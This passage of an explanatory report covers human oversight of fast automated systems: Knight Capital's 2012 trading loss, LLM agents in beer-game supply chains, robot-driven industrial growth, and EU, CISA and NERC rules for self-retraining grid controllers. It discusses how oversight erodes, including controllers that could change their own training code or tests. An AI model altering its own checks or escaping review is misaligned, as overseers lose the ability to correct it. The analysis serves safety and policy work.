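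3. In 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. In late July, Knight installed the new code over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work.
5. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted.

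In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had more than an hour's warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

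After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders with the reused flag kept arriving, and because those servers still held Power Peg, the seven began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

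Rolling back to the previous version is a standard response to a bad update. It failed at Knight because the incoming orders had also changed, so the old code was running under conditions it wasn't written for. Engineers who rely on an earlier version as a fallback need to test it against current conditions.

Knight's failure is relevant to controllers that change themselves, even though its router did not. Knight lost track of which code was on which server after one planned update to eight machines. If many controllers each retrained overnight, engineers would have far more versions to track and combinations to test. An outside check is easier to maintain because it does not depend on the version. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault whatever code was running.

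### Price swings too fast for people

Staff at Knight had minutes to act, but some price swings end before anyone can respond. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for such swings in price data from several US exchanges between 2006 and 2011, recorded to the millisecond. They counted a swing if, in less than 1.5 seconds, a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent. They found 18,520, an average of at least a dozen per trading day across all the stocks.

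Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of price swings lasting more than a second fitted a power law, in which large events are rarer than small ones by a regular ratio. The fit broke down when they included shorter swings, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to notice a checkmate, so they concluded that only machines trade below these durations.

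They explain the change with a model in which traders choose from a limited set of strategies. If each strategy uses the last m price movements, the model has 2^(m+1) strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, and 160 programs would average ten per strategy. Many of them then buy or sell at the same moment, and the price jumps. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, so few programs share one.

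The model fits the pattern, but the data did not identify who was trading, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) make a good case for one in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*. They applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two later years and found 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. About a third of the 2021 swings came on one day, mostly in American Airlines shares, when traders who had bet against certain stocks rushed to buy them back.

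The gap between the best prices for buying and selling widened before the swings began, and the biggest jumps often came with little trading. Henrichs and colleagues infer that many swings start when traders cancel their standing offers and an ordinary order then arrives while the gap is wide. A person could place that order as easily as a program could. The evidence leaves room for other causes, but it shows why a swing can be too fast for people to stop even if machines didn't start it.

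### Halts, price bands and pre-trade limits

The safeguard that paused the E-mini was designed to interrupt chains of stop orders. A stop order tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a chain would have moved the E-mini's price more than 6 index points, about 0.6 percent, the exchange halted trading. During the halt, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. Trading then resumed with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. An auction gathers everyone's orders before setting a price, so nobody gains by selling a few milliseconds before the rest.

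After the crash, the SEC approved halts for individual stocks. If a stock's price changed by 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every US market. SEC staff also planned to consider price bands, which block trades outside a set range but allow trading within it. US exchanges introduced these bands in 2013. A band would have prevented the one-penny trades, but it can also keep a price from falling when real news justifies the drop, so it works best together with a halt.

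Pre-trade limits act earlier, when a broker's computer checks an order before sending it to an exchange. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

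Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit in about a second. Only a program could have acted on the limit in time.

The evidence that trading halts work is encouraging but limited. The E-mini stopped falling right after the pause, even though the fund company's program kept selling, which suggests that buyers needed time to return. But this is one event, and nobody knows how the price would have moved without the pause. FIA, a futures industry association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, although the number of standing orders remained much lower than before. Knight's case shows how much a broker can lose without a working pre-trade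 limit, but a comparison of brokers with and without such limits would be stronger evidence.

### Why a market is easier to pause than a power grid

A market can pause because buyers and sellers don't have to trade at any particular moment. During a halt, people keep what they own and their orders stay pending. A power grid can't pause in this way, because stopping the flow of electricity is a blackout. E-mini trading resumed after five seconds, while parts of Spain had no power for up to 16 hours.

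Exchanges can also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades, as they did after the flash crash. But if a firm buys one security and sells another to offset the risk, cancelling only one of those trades leaves it exposed. Some firms traded less on 6 May because they feared this. A grid operator has no such remedy, because it cannot undo a power cut that has already stopped a train or spoiled a hospital's medicines.

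## Supply chains run by AI agents

Companies order goods over days or weeks, so people have far more time to intervene in a supply chain than in a stock market or a power grid. A supply chain can still get out of control, because orders and deliveries take time and each company sees only its own part of the chain. Wiener's bottle factory failed in a similar way, because the owner learned about the unsold bottles too late.

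### The beer game and the bullwhip effect

The standard way to teach this problem is the beer game, a classroom simulation that Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s to explain swings in production at General Electric. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to one another. They pay for every case they hold in stock and twice as much for every case they owe.

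Suppose that goods take two weeks to arrive and companies order once a week. Each company then wants its stock and outstanding orders to cover three weeks of demand. If it expects future demand to match the latest order it received, its rule is

new order = latest order received + 3 × change since the previous order received

Customers have been buying 10 cases a week and now buy 11. The retailer orders 14 cases, 11 to replace what it sold and 3 to raise its cover from 30 cases to 33. The retailer's order is 4 cases larger than before, so the wholesaler orders 26, 14 to replace what it sold and 12 to raise its own cover. When the rule gives a negative number, a company orders nothing until it has used up its excess stock.

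| Company | Usual order | Largest order | Weeks without an order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Wholesaler | 10 | 26 | 0 |
| Distributor | 10 | 74 | 4 |
| Factory | 10 | 266 | 22 |

When customers want one more case a week, the factory starts 266 cases and then brews nothing for five months. Swings in orders grow along the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. Each of the four companies multiplies the rise by four, so it reaches 256 cases (4^4) at the factory. If goods arrived immediately, one week of stock would be enough, so each company would only double the rise and the factory's largest order would be 26 cases.

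Every company in this example follows a sensible rule. People often do worse because they give too little weight to goods they have ordered but not yet received, and so order them again.

### Agents against student teams

In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) gave each of the four jobs to an agent running on a general-purpose language model. They compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 undergraduates who had played in teams at Georgia Tech. The best agents ran on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with a spending limit and information about customer demand, and their costs were 67 percent below the students' average. Older models did much worse than the students.

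That average makes the students look weaker than most of them were. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), a longer paper on the same experiments, lists the cost for each team. The average over 20 weeks was 3,207, but the median was 1,735, because four of the 11 teams did very badly. Agents running on GPT-5 mini without extra help averaged 2,142, a third below the students' average but worse than seven of the teams. The best Llama agents averaged 1,063 and beat seven of the teams. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, whose cost of 208,920 would have made the agents look far better.

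The 2026 paper also reports an 80 percent saving with a small model from the Qwen family, though the version given in its text differs from the one in its table.

### Different results from identical games

The agents were much less predictable than their averages suggest. The researchers ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each model with identical customer demand:

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
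|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The retailer's orders varied little between runs, but the variation was larger further up the chain and increased as the weeks passed. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* calls this the "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents' decisions must have caused it.

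A simplified mathematical model in the paper explains how small random errors grow. Each company multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks of demand it tries to cover and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. In the example above, θ is 3 and λ is 1, so Γ is 25. If the forecast gives the latest order a weight of only 0.1, Γ falls to about 1.7. Cautious forecasting therefore helps a great deal, but every agent still adds errors of its own.

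Asking a model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make the agents reliable. The researchers conclude that the models lacked a stable ordering rule, since they overreacted to shortages or ignored goods already on the way. Taking the most common answer can remove random errors but won't correct a bad ordering rule.

A spending limit of twice total customer demand worked much better because it stopped agents from placing huge orders in response to a shortage. The limit is a simple safety envelope, but a real company does not know future demand and could set the limit too low for a genuine surge.

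Joint training, in which one model learned from the results of all four jobs, reduced costs the most. Training a separate model for each job on that job's own costs made the chain perform worse than no training. This is a serious problem for real supply chains, where the four jobs belong to companies with different owners who may not want to share their cost data. The training was not recursive self-improvement, because people designed it and the trained agents did not alter themselves during the game.

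### Shared information

Long and colleagues also added a central "orchestrator", an agent that could see the whole chain and pass on information but made no decisions. When it shared that week's customer demand with every agent, costs fell by 18 percent for GPT-5 mini and 25 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how demand varied helped an older model, GPT-4o mini, but made the newer models perform worse than with current demand alone. Sharing data on stocks and deliveries often increased the bullwhip effect.

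Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for stock data in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. When they ran the game with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, sharing stock levels made orders steadier in all four of their main comparisons. Demand in their game varied randomly within a range the agents knew, while Long and colleagues used a single lasting jump in demand. The two studies also used different models and instructions, so a company can't assume that information useful to one set of agents will help another.

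Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple formula that tracked average recent demand and accounted for goods already on order. It produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect, while the language-model agents produced a clear one. Companies already have ordering software based on such formulas, so beating students is a weak test for an agent that might replace it.

### What the beer game leaves out

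The game has one product, fixed delivery times and a single supplier for each company, and an agent playing it never has to decide whether a supplier's promise is credible. Real planners deal with thousands of products, some of them perishable, that share lorries and shelves. Their suppliers go bankrupt, ports close, and customers order more than they need when they expect rationing.

These omissions could favour either agents or people. Agents might handle thousands of products more easily, while people might cope better with a strike or a war. The game is good evidence that local decisions and delays can make a chain of agents unstable, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much money a company would save.

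### What companies let AI decide in 2026

Executives whom McDaniel met at industry conferences say AI has been part of supply chains for at least a decade (*Advancing the Mind, Body and Soul of Sentient Operations*, 2026). Much of this AI forecasts demand, plans stock or chooses delivery routes. Software can usually redirect a lorry or send a warehouse robot to another shelf without approval, because mistakes are minor and staff can correct them.

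Few companies are reorganising their work around AI. Gartner (2026), a business research company, surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025 and found that 17 percent were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes. The trade publication Supply & Demand Chain Executive reports that full automation should for now be limited to low-risk decisions because the technology is immature and there are problems with data.

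*Flowr* (2026) describes how approval can work in a supermarket chain. An agent calculates what each shop needs, chooses suppliers and drafts the purchase orders. It sends a product to a person for review if confidence in the demand forecast is below 0.70 or if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80. A supervisor then receives a summary of the whole order for approval.

This keeps a person in the loop, but how much that person can catch depends on the scores. A wrong forecast that scores 0.9 gets no special review, and a supervisor is unlikely to notice it in a summary of thousands of products. As with Google's cooling recommendations, there may be too many decisions to review carefully.

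Workd, a consultancy, recommends that for moderate risks, such as switching to a backup supplier, the agent announce its plan and proceed unless someone objects within a set time. Workd would keep human approval for new supplier contracts and for the response to major disruptions. This advice doesn't show what companies actually do. Gartner (2026) expects human intervention to decline, predicting that by 2031 companies will resolve 60 percent of supply chain disruptions without it.

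### Why logistics matters to self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement through software alone is limited to the chips already available. If AI also ran mines, factories and transport, it could increase the supply of chips and the power plants and data centers they need. More compute would allow more AI research, and better AI could then run the factories more efficiently. Growth in robots or steel would not be recursive self-improvement unless it also led to better AI.

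In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) describes a loop that starts with people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, which build chip factories and data centers. Altman says progress would then be "quite different", but he does not estimate how long any step would take.

*The industrial explosion*, a summary of work at Forethought, divides the process into three stages:

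1. AI directs human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers, and the robots and factories together produce a full copy of themselves about once a year.
3. Very small machines assemble products through nanotechnology.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world* discusses the case that output could later double every week. That speed depends on machines nobody has built, so existing evidence can test only the claim that output doubles every year in the second stage.

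Forethought's researchers argue that the case for a self-sustaining loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a second robot factory can use the same design as the first, whereas better software requires new ideas, which get harder to find. Returns to research therefore matter less in physical industry, and the main question is how long a factory takes to build another.

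### Could industrial output double every year?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast the economy could grow if AI could do all the work people do. Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He assumed no other new technology and found that an economy that reinvested its output could double about every year, or in well under two years when he included construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

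Construction delays slow such growth but don't stop it. Suppose every factory makes enough equipment in a year for one more factory. If each new factory opens at once, the number of factories doubles every 12 months. If each takes another year to build, the yearly count goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and doubles about every 17 months. With two years of building, it doubles about every 22 months.

These rates apply to an economy that is already fully automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and to double again in about another two.

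Building the first million robots would also take time. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. Robots also need precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if every suitable reducer were used in a humanoid.

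If capable robots caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the industry could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Altman's first million would then arrive around the end of the decade. Denain and Rivière assume people still run the factories, so robots that helped build other robots could shorten the later stages.

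Binder gives mining little weight because it makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. But a small industry can still delay a large one if nothing can replace its product, as with the reducers. Early on, robot makers could take metal from other uses. If robots used 0.1 percent of a metal's supply and their production doubled every year, they would need all of it after ten years. Mining companies would have those ten years to open new mines, which may be enough time for some metals but not for others.

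Permits could also delay mines, power lines and factories. Binder replies that if one state or country refuses a project, another will accept it and become much richer. That is a good reason to doubt that regulation would stop the process everywhere, but companies would still lose years if they had to move a project somewhere without suitable ports, power or suppliers.

Tasks that only people can do are a further limit. Binder argues that if these make up one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take them on, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works for jobs that people can learn quickly, but less well for commissioning a chip factory, because experienced engineers are scarce and a former lorry driver could not soon do their work.

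The physical loop feeds back into AI research slowly because chips take a long time to produce. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip was scheduled to take about 13 months from finished design to deployment, using existing factories. If the loop also included building the chip factory and its power supply, the first cycle would take years. People would therefore have time to inspect sites and withhold permits, though agents within the loop could still place orders faster than people could review them.

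## Rules on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure

Governments need rules on how people oversee AI that already controls a power grid or a waterworks. They can delay a new factory by withholding a permit, but that does not help them supervise a system already in service. Two useful tests of an oversight rule are whether a person could comply with it when the system acts at machine speed, and whether it still works after the system has changed itself.

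Some of the existing rules are law, and others are only advice:

| Rules | Where | Status | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | European Union | Law | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Guidance on AI in industrial control, by the US agency CISA and its partners | Seven countries | Advice | Published in December 2025 |
| CIP-010, a standard for changes to grid computers | North America | Law for the systems it covers | In force, with a revision due in 2028 |

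### Which infrastructure systems the EU counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines AI systems broadly and includes those that adapt after deployment. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an AI agent is not necessarily one of them.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its provider intends it for one of the eight areas listed in Annex III. The entry for critical infrastructure, as adopted in 2024, covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

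Whether the Act treats an AI system in critical infrastructure as high-risk depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". The Act defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people or equipment but that the infrastructure does not need to function, such as water pressure monitors. An AI controller that keeps grid voltage steady fits the definition because its failure could cause a blackout, but it fits the recital badly because a grid can't function without voltage control. Recitals guide interpretation but do not override the articles, so the controller is probably high-risk, though its provider could argue otherwise.

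Some engineers read the Act more broadly. Picault and Goubet (2026), who work for the French grid operator RTE, write in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* that power grids are critical infrastructure and must therefore ensure human oversight under the Act. Their policy is sensible, but the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, not of all the software a grid company runs.

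None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for the other systems they cover. Controllers already in service before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Nightly retraining would probably not count as such a change, because it alters a controller's parameters but not its design. A self-changing controller installed in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

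### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the temptation to trust its output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
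- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The company that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For infrastructure, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and intervene when needed. When the system acts at machine speed, that person can reverse a setting only after it takes effect. This is useful if the controller has disconnected a reactor too early, but much less useful if it has already caused a citywide blackout.

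A power grid can't pause the way a stock exchange can, so stopping its controller safely means handing over immediately to other working controls. Google's cooling system does this by returning to its conventional rules. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets providers build oversight measures into the system, and an automatic handover could be one of them. A person pressing a button would have been too slow in the last seconds before the Iberian blackout.

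Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. The criticism is fair for single fast actions but weaker over longer periods, because an engineer can read the day's log and decide whether to keep the controller in service tomorrow. Overnight retraining would make that harder.

### Planned and unplanned changes

Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For critical infrastructure under Annex III, the provider carries out this check itself, without involving an outside body.

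A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider decided on them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

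The exception mentions performance as well as the system. A provider who writes only "the controller will retrain every night" has described a procedure without specifying how well the controller will perform afterwards. To rely on the exception, the provider would probably have to state performance limits and a way to check them.

Article 15 adds a duty to address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a controller connects a reactor whenever it predicts that the voltage will rise. Its records will contain few cases in which it waited and the voltage stayed safe, so retraining may reinforce an unnecessary response.

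According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. The Act's exception for planned learning shows that lawmakers expected some change, so the criticism is too strong for a controller that repeats a fixed training procedure. It is much more convincing for an agent that rewrites its own training code, because no provider could specify the results in advance.

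A provider's assessment of an AI system can become a poor guide even if nobody changes the system, because performance can also change with the surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an AI agent that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's offices. An improved version did much better there, but it lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console.

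### Advice from CISA and its partners

The most specific advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the computers that open valves at a waterworks. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI agents as well as other machine learning systems.

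The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. If an AI system only makes recommendations, operators can put these through the approval process they already use for other changes. The agencies urge more caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

They also address AI that updates control logic, the instructions that determine how equipment responds. Operators should use safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the state of the system to determine when a person has to intervene. For example, a voltage controller might run by itself between 390 and 410 kV and call an engineer outside that range. This limits the number of decisions that reach a person, but the engineer still needs time to work out what is wrong, and something else must keep the grid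 stable in the meantime.

CISA and its partners recommend fallbacks to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how far the AI's performance can fall before the fallback takes over, and their emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff also need to keep their manual skills and practise checking the AI's output against other sensors, or against what they can see and hear. Manual control is a reasonable fallback for a slow process such as filling a reservoir, but a voltage collapse is too fast for it, so only the automatic fallback would help.

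The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. The advice does not rule out other uses. The agencies note that companies typically use language models in business networks and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment.

The guidance is less strict about systems that change themselves than its advice on human control might suggest. The agencies recommend continually updating models with new operating data, because a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, and validating models in simulation before deployment. A company could follow both recommendations and retrain a model every night, as long as it tested every version. The guidance sets no minimum test and does not specify who should approve the result.

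To keep out attackers, the agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way back in. This recommendation works for an AI adviser that predicts when a generator needs maintenance, but it is difficult to combine with live AI control, because a controller outside the network has to send commands back into it.

### How North American grid operators must handle changes

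NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the grid, and they become binding in the United States once the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves them. The current standard for changes to computer systems is CIP-010-4. Texas RE, the body that oversees compliance in Texas, explains how it starts, and myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 1.3* gives the deadline for the final step:

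1. The operator records a baseline for each system or group of systems. It lists the operating system or firmware, other installed software (including custom software), open network ports and security patches.
2. Before making a change that departs from the baseline, the operator authorises and documents it, and works out which security controls it could affect.
3. For the most important systems, the operator tests the change before using it in production, where this is technically feasible, and records the results.
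4. After the change, the operator verifies that the security controls still work and updates the baseline within 30 days.

People can comply with this standard however fast the grid operates, because it governs changes to software rather than the software's actions. The required tests show whether a change has weakened security controls, such as access restrictions, but not whether a new version of a controller will make good decisions about voltage. Other NERC standards hold operators responsible for running the grid within safe limits, but they don't specify how to test a controller that learns.

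The baseline rules cover systems whose failure would have a high or medium impact on the grid, and some associated equipment. In a plan for future standards, NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology used to generate, transmit and balance power is now outside those categories. An AI controller at a small solar plant may therefore not be covered, even though many such plants acting together can destabilise a grid, as they did in Spain.

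The standards do not address AI. Energy Central, a trade site, notes that nearly all predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* adds that their drafters did not have self-learning or frequently updated systems in mind. HSI sells services to the industry, but the baseline list confirms its point, since it has no entry for a model's learned parameters.

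A revision is coming, though not because of AI. In its order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (19 March 2026), FERC approved 11 revised standards to accommodate virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several simulated computers. Engineers can create and delete these simulated computers in minutes, so a fixed baseline suits them poorly. *Securing Tomorrow’s Grid*, an article on the proposed standards, describes a shift from updating rigid baselines to authorising changes. That approach could also suit software that retrains often. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) counts the changes to CIP-010 among the most significant for operators.

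FERC was concerned about the phrase "per system capability", which appears in several of the revised rules and lets operators apply an exception without asking first. It wants criteria for when they may do so. Those criteria could matter for AI, because without them an operator might decide for itself that a learning controller can't support some of the required controls.

The revised CIP standards on virtualization take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The drafting history in NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024) begins in March 2016, so the revision will have taken 12 years. A standard for learning controllers begun today would take effect in 2038 if it took as long.

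For now, NERC is taking part in voluntary work as a founding member of SAFERai.power, an EPRI initiative that will produce a risk framework covering levels of autonomy, guardrails and types of use. In T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, calls it critical to understand the benefits and risks of AI as utilities adopt it more widely, but his statement sets no limit on AI in real-time operation.

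### A grid controller that retrains every night

Suppose a grid company installs an AI controller that switches reactors and adjusts solar inverts once a second. Every night the controller retrains on the day's data, and the new version takes over at 4 a.m. Separate equipment limits how many reactors the controller can switch in a minute. Nobody can review 86,400 decisions a day, so in practice people can control only the limits, the fallback and the nightly update.

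If the controller is high-risk under the EU AI Act and the duties already apply, the provider's original assessment would describe the training procedure, the permitted actions, the range of acceptable performance and the test that each version must pass. A version that stays within this plan needs no new assessment. If the company later lets the controller manage batteries as well, and this affects compliance, the change is a substantial modification. The same applies if the controller starts to alter its own training code in ways that affect compliance, because the plan did not cover that.

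A company that followed CISA's advice would run each new version in simulation before 4 a.m. and keep conventional controls ready to take over. It would also log the controller's inputs and outputs and have an engineer step in when a safety threshold is crossed. These are good practices, but the guidance gives no regulator the power to punish a company that skips them.

In North America, the effect of the rules depends on whether new parameters count as a change to the "custom software" in the baseline. If they do, the company must authorise and document every nightly update, or find a form of authorisation that covers a series of them. It has 30 days to update the baseline, so about 30 versions could go into service before the first has to be recorded, and staff could lose track of them, as staff at Knight Capital did. If new parameters don't count, the controller's behaviour could change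 every night without a change to its official baseline. In both cases, a version that would cause a blackout could pass the security tests.

The thresholds that AI companies set for their own models would not help here, because they concern how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Should a person approve every update?

A grid company could reasonably object that the controller loses the advantage of learning quickly if an engineer must approve every update. If a proper review takes three days, nightly updates are impossible, and hurrying the approvals would be little better.

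This objection applies more strongly to approving every action than to approving every update. A controller that retrains once a week still learns from all its data, only a few days later. Its engineers would have 52 versions a year to review, instead of the 365 produced by daily retraining. The delay would do little harm while the grid changes slowly, but more in the week after a large solar plant connects. Picault and Goubet propose a similar compromise for AI agents that run grid studies, in which an expert approves the plan and validates critical actions but does not carry out every step. They have not tested it on live control.

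Another option, under the European rules, is to approve the learning procedure and its limits once, then use an automatic test to check each version. This allows nightly learning, but the test must replace most of the reviewer's work. Suppose a new version would fail in one emergency out of every 10,000. A test with 10,000 randomly chosen emergencies would miss the fault 37 percent of the time. Finding it with 95 percent probability takes about 30,000 emergencies. At ten seconds each, 20 computers could run those simulations in a little over four hours, so a thorough test fits into a night if the simulator is accurate.

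The comparison also has to be with the right version. If the test accepts any controller that performs at most 0.1 percent worse than the previous night's, a year of small declines could leave

0.999^365 ≈ 0.69

of the original performance, a loss of 31 percent, without a single failed test. The company should therefore compare each version with the one that its engineers originally approved, and keep the test where the controller can't change it.

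## How self-changing systems at machine speed would shrink oversight

Reviewing or testing every update delays a self-changing controller, which is only useful if it can adapt in time. Any judgment about the loss of oversight has to start with what people would gain by accepting it.

### The case for self-changing controllers

Fixed settings go out of date as a grid changes. Suppose a relay takes a quarter of a second to act, and engineers set it when a large fault made the frequency fall by 1 Hz per second. At that rate, the frequency drops another 0.25 Hz before the relay acts. If the grid later has half as much rotating energy, the frequency falls twice as fast and drops another 0.5 Hz. A controller that learned from recent data could act earlier, without waiting for an engineer to notice that the setting was out of date.

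Attackers also use software, and if a program can try a new way into a water company's pumps every minute, a defence that needs two days to approve each change will always be behind. Delay does harm in ordinary failures too. It cost Knight Capital money, and a delay in restoring power can kill people who rely on medical equipment at home.

Different people support different parts of this case. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge supported the part about speed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms. She wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. CISA and its partners recommend continually updating models with new data, and Luo and colleagues built a cooling controller that retrained every day. None of them proposes that a controller rewrite its own learning method while it runs a power grid.

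The case for speed is much stronger than the case for self-modification. Sweden's reactive power devices acted within seconds in 2022 using fixed rules. Large solar plants take months to build, so weekly or monthly controller updates would usually keep up with new ones. Attacks are the best argument for faster learning, since they can change within minutes. But a controller that learns from live data also gives attackers a new target, because they can feed it false readings.

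### Six ways to lose oversight

People can lose oversight of a controller in at least six ways, and most of them don't require the controller to change itself.

| How oversight shrinks | What is enough to cause it | What self-modification adds |
|---|---|---|
| Actions finish before review | Speed | Nothing |
| Decisions outnumber reviewers | A large number of decisions | Updates that also need review |
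| The tested version is no longer the running one | Any change after the test | A steady supply of changes |
| Explanations lag behind the code | Changes that operators have not studied | More frequent changes |
| Operators lose skill | Automation that rarely fails | Less use for the skills they keep |
| Nobody can afford to switch the system off | Dependence on it | Fallbacks that no longer fit |

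Wiener had already argued that a machine can finish acting before people can interfere. Bainbridge added that a fast computer is hard to supervise even when it works properly. It uses more measurements than a person can and decides sooner, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable overall. But if a company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the job, the operator has no sound basis for judging that.

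A large number of decisions can overwhelm reviewers even when each decision is slow. If 1,000 controllers each make a decision every five minutes, they make 12,000 an hour. At two minutes per review, checking them all takes 400 reviewers working at all times. Checking a random 1 percent takes only four. But if one decision in 10,000 is bad, those four will take about 83 hours on average to find the first bad one, and by then the controllers will have made about 100 bad decisions.

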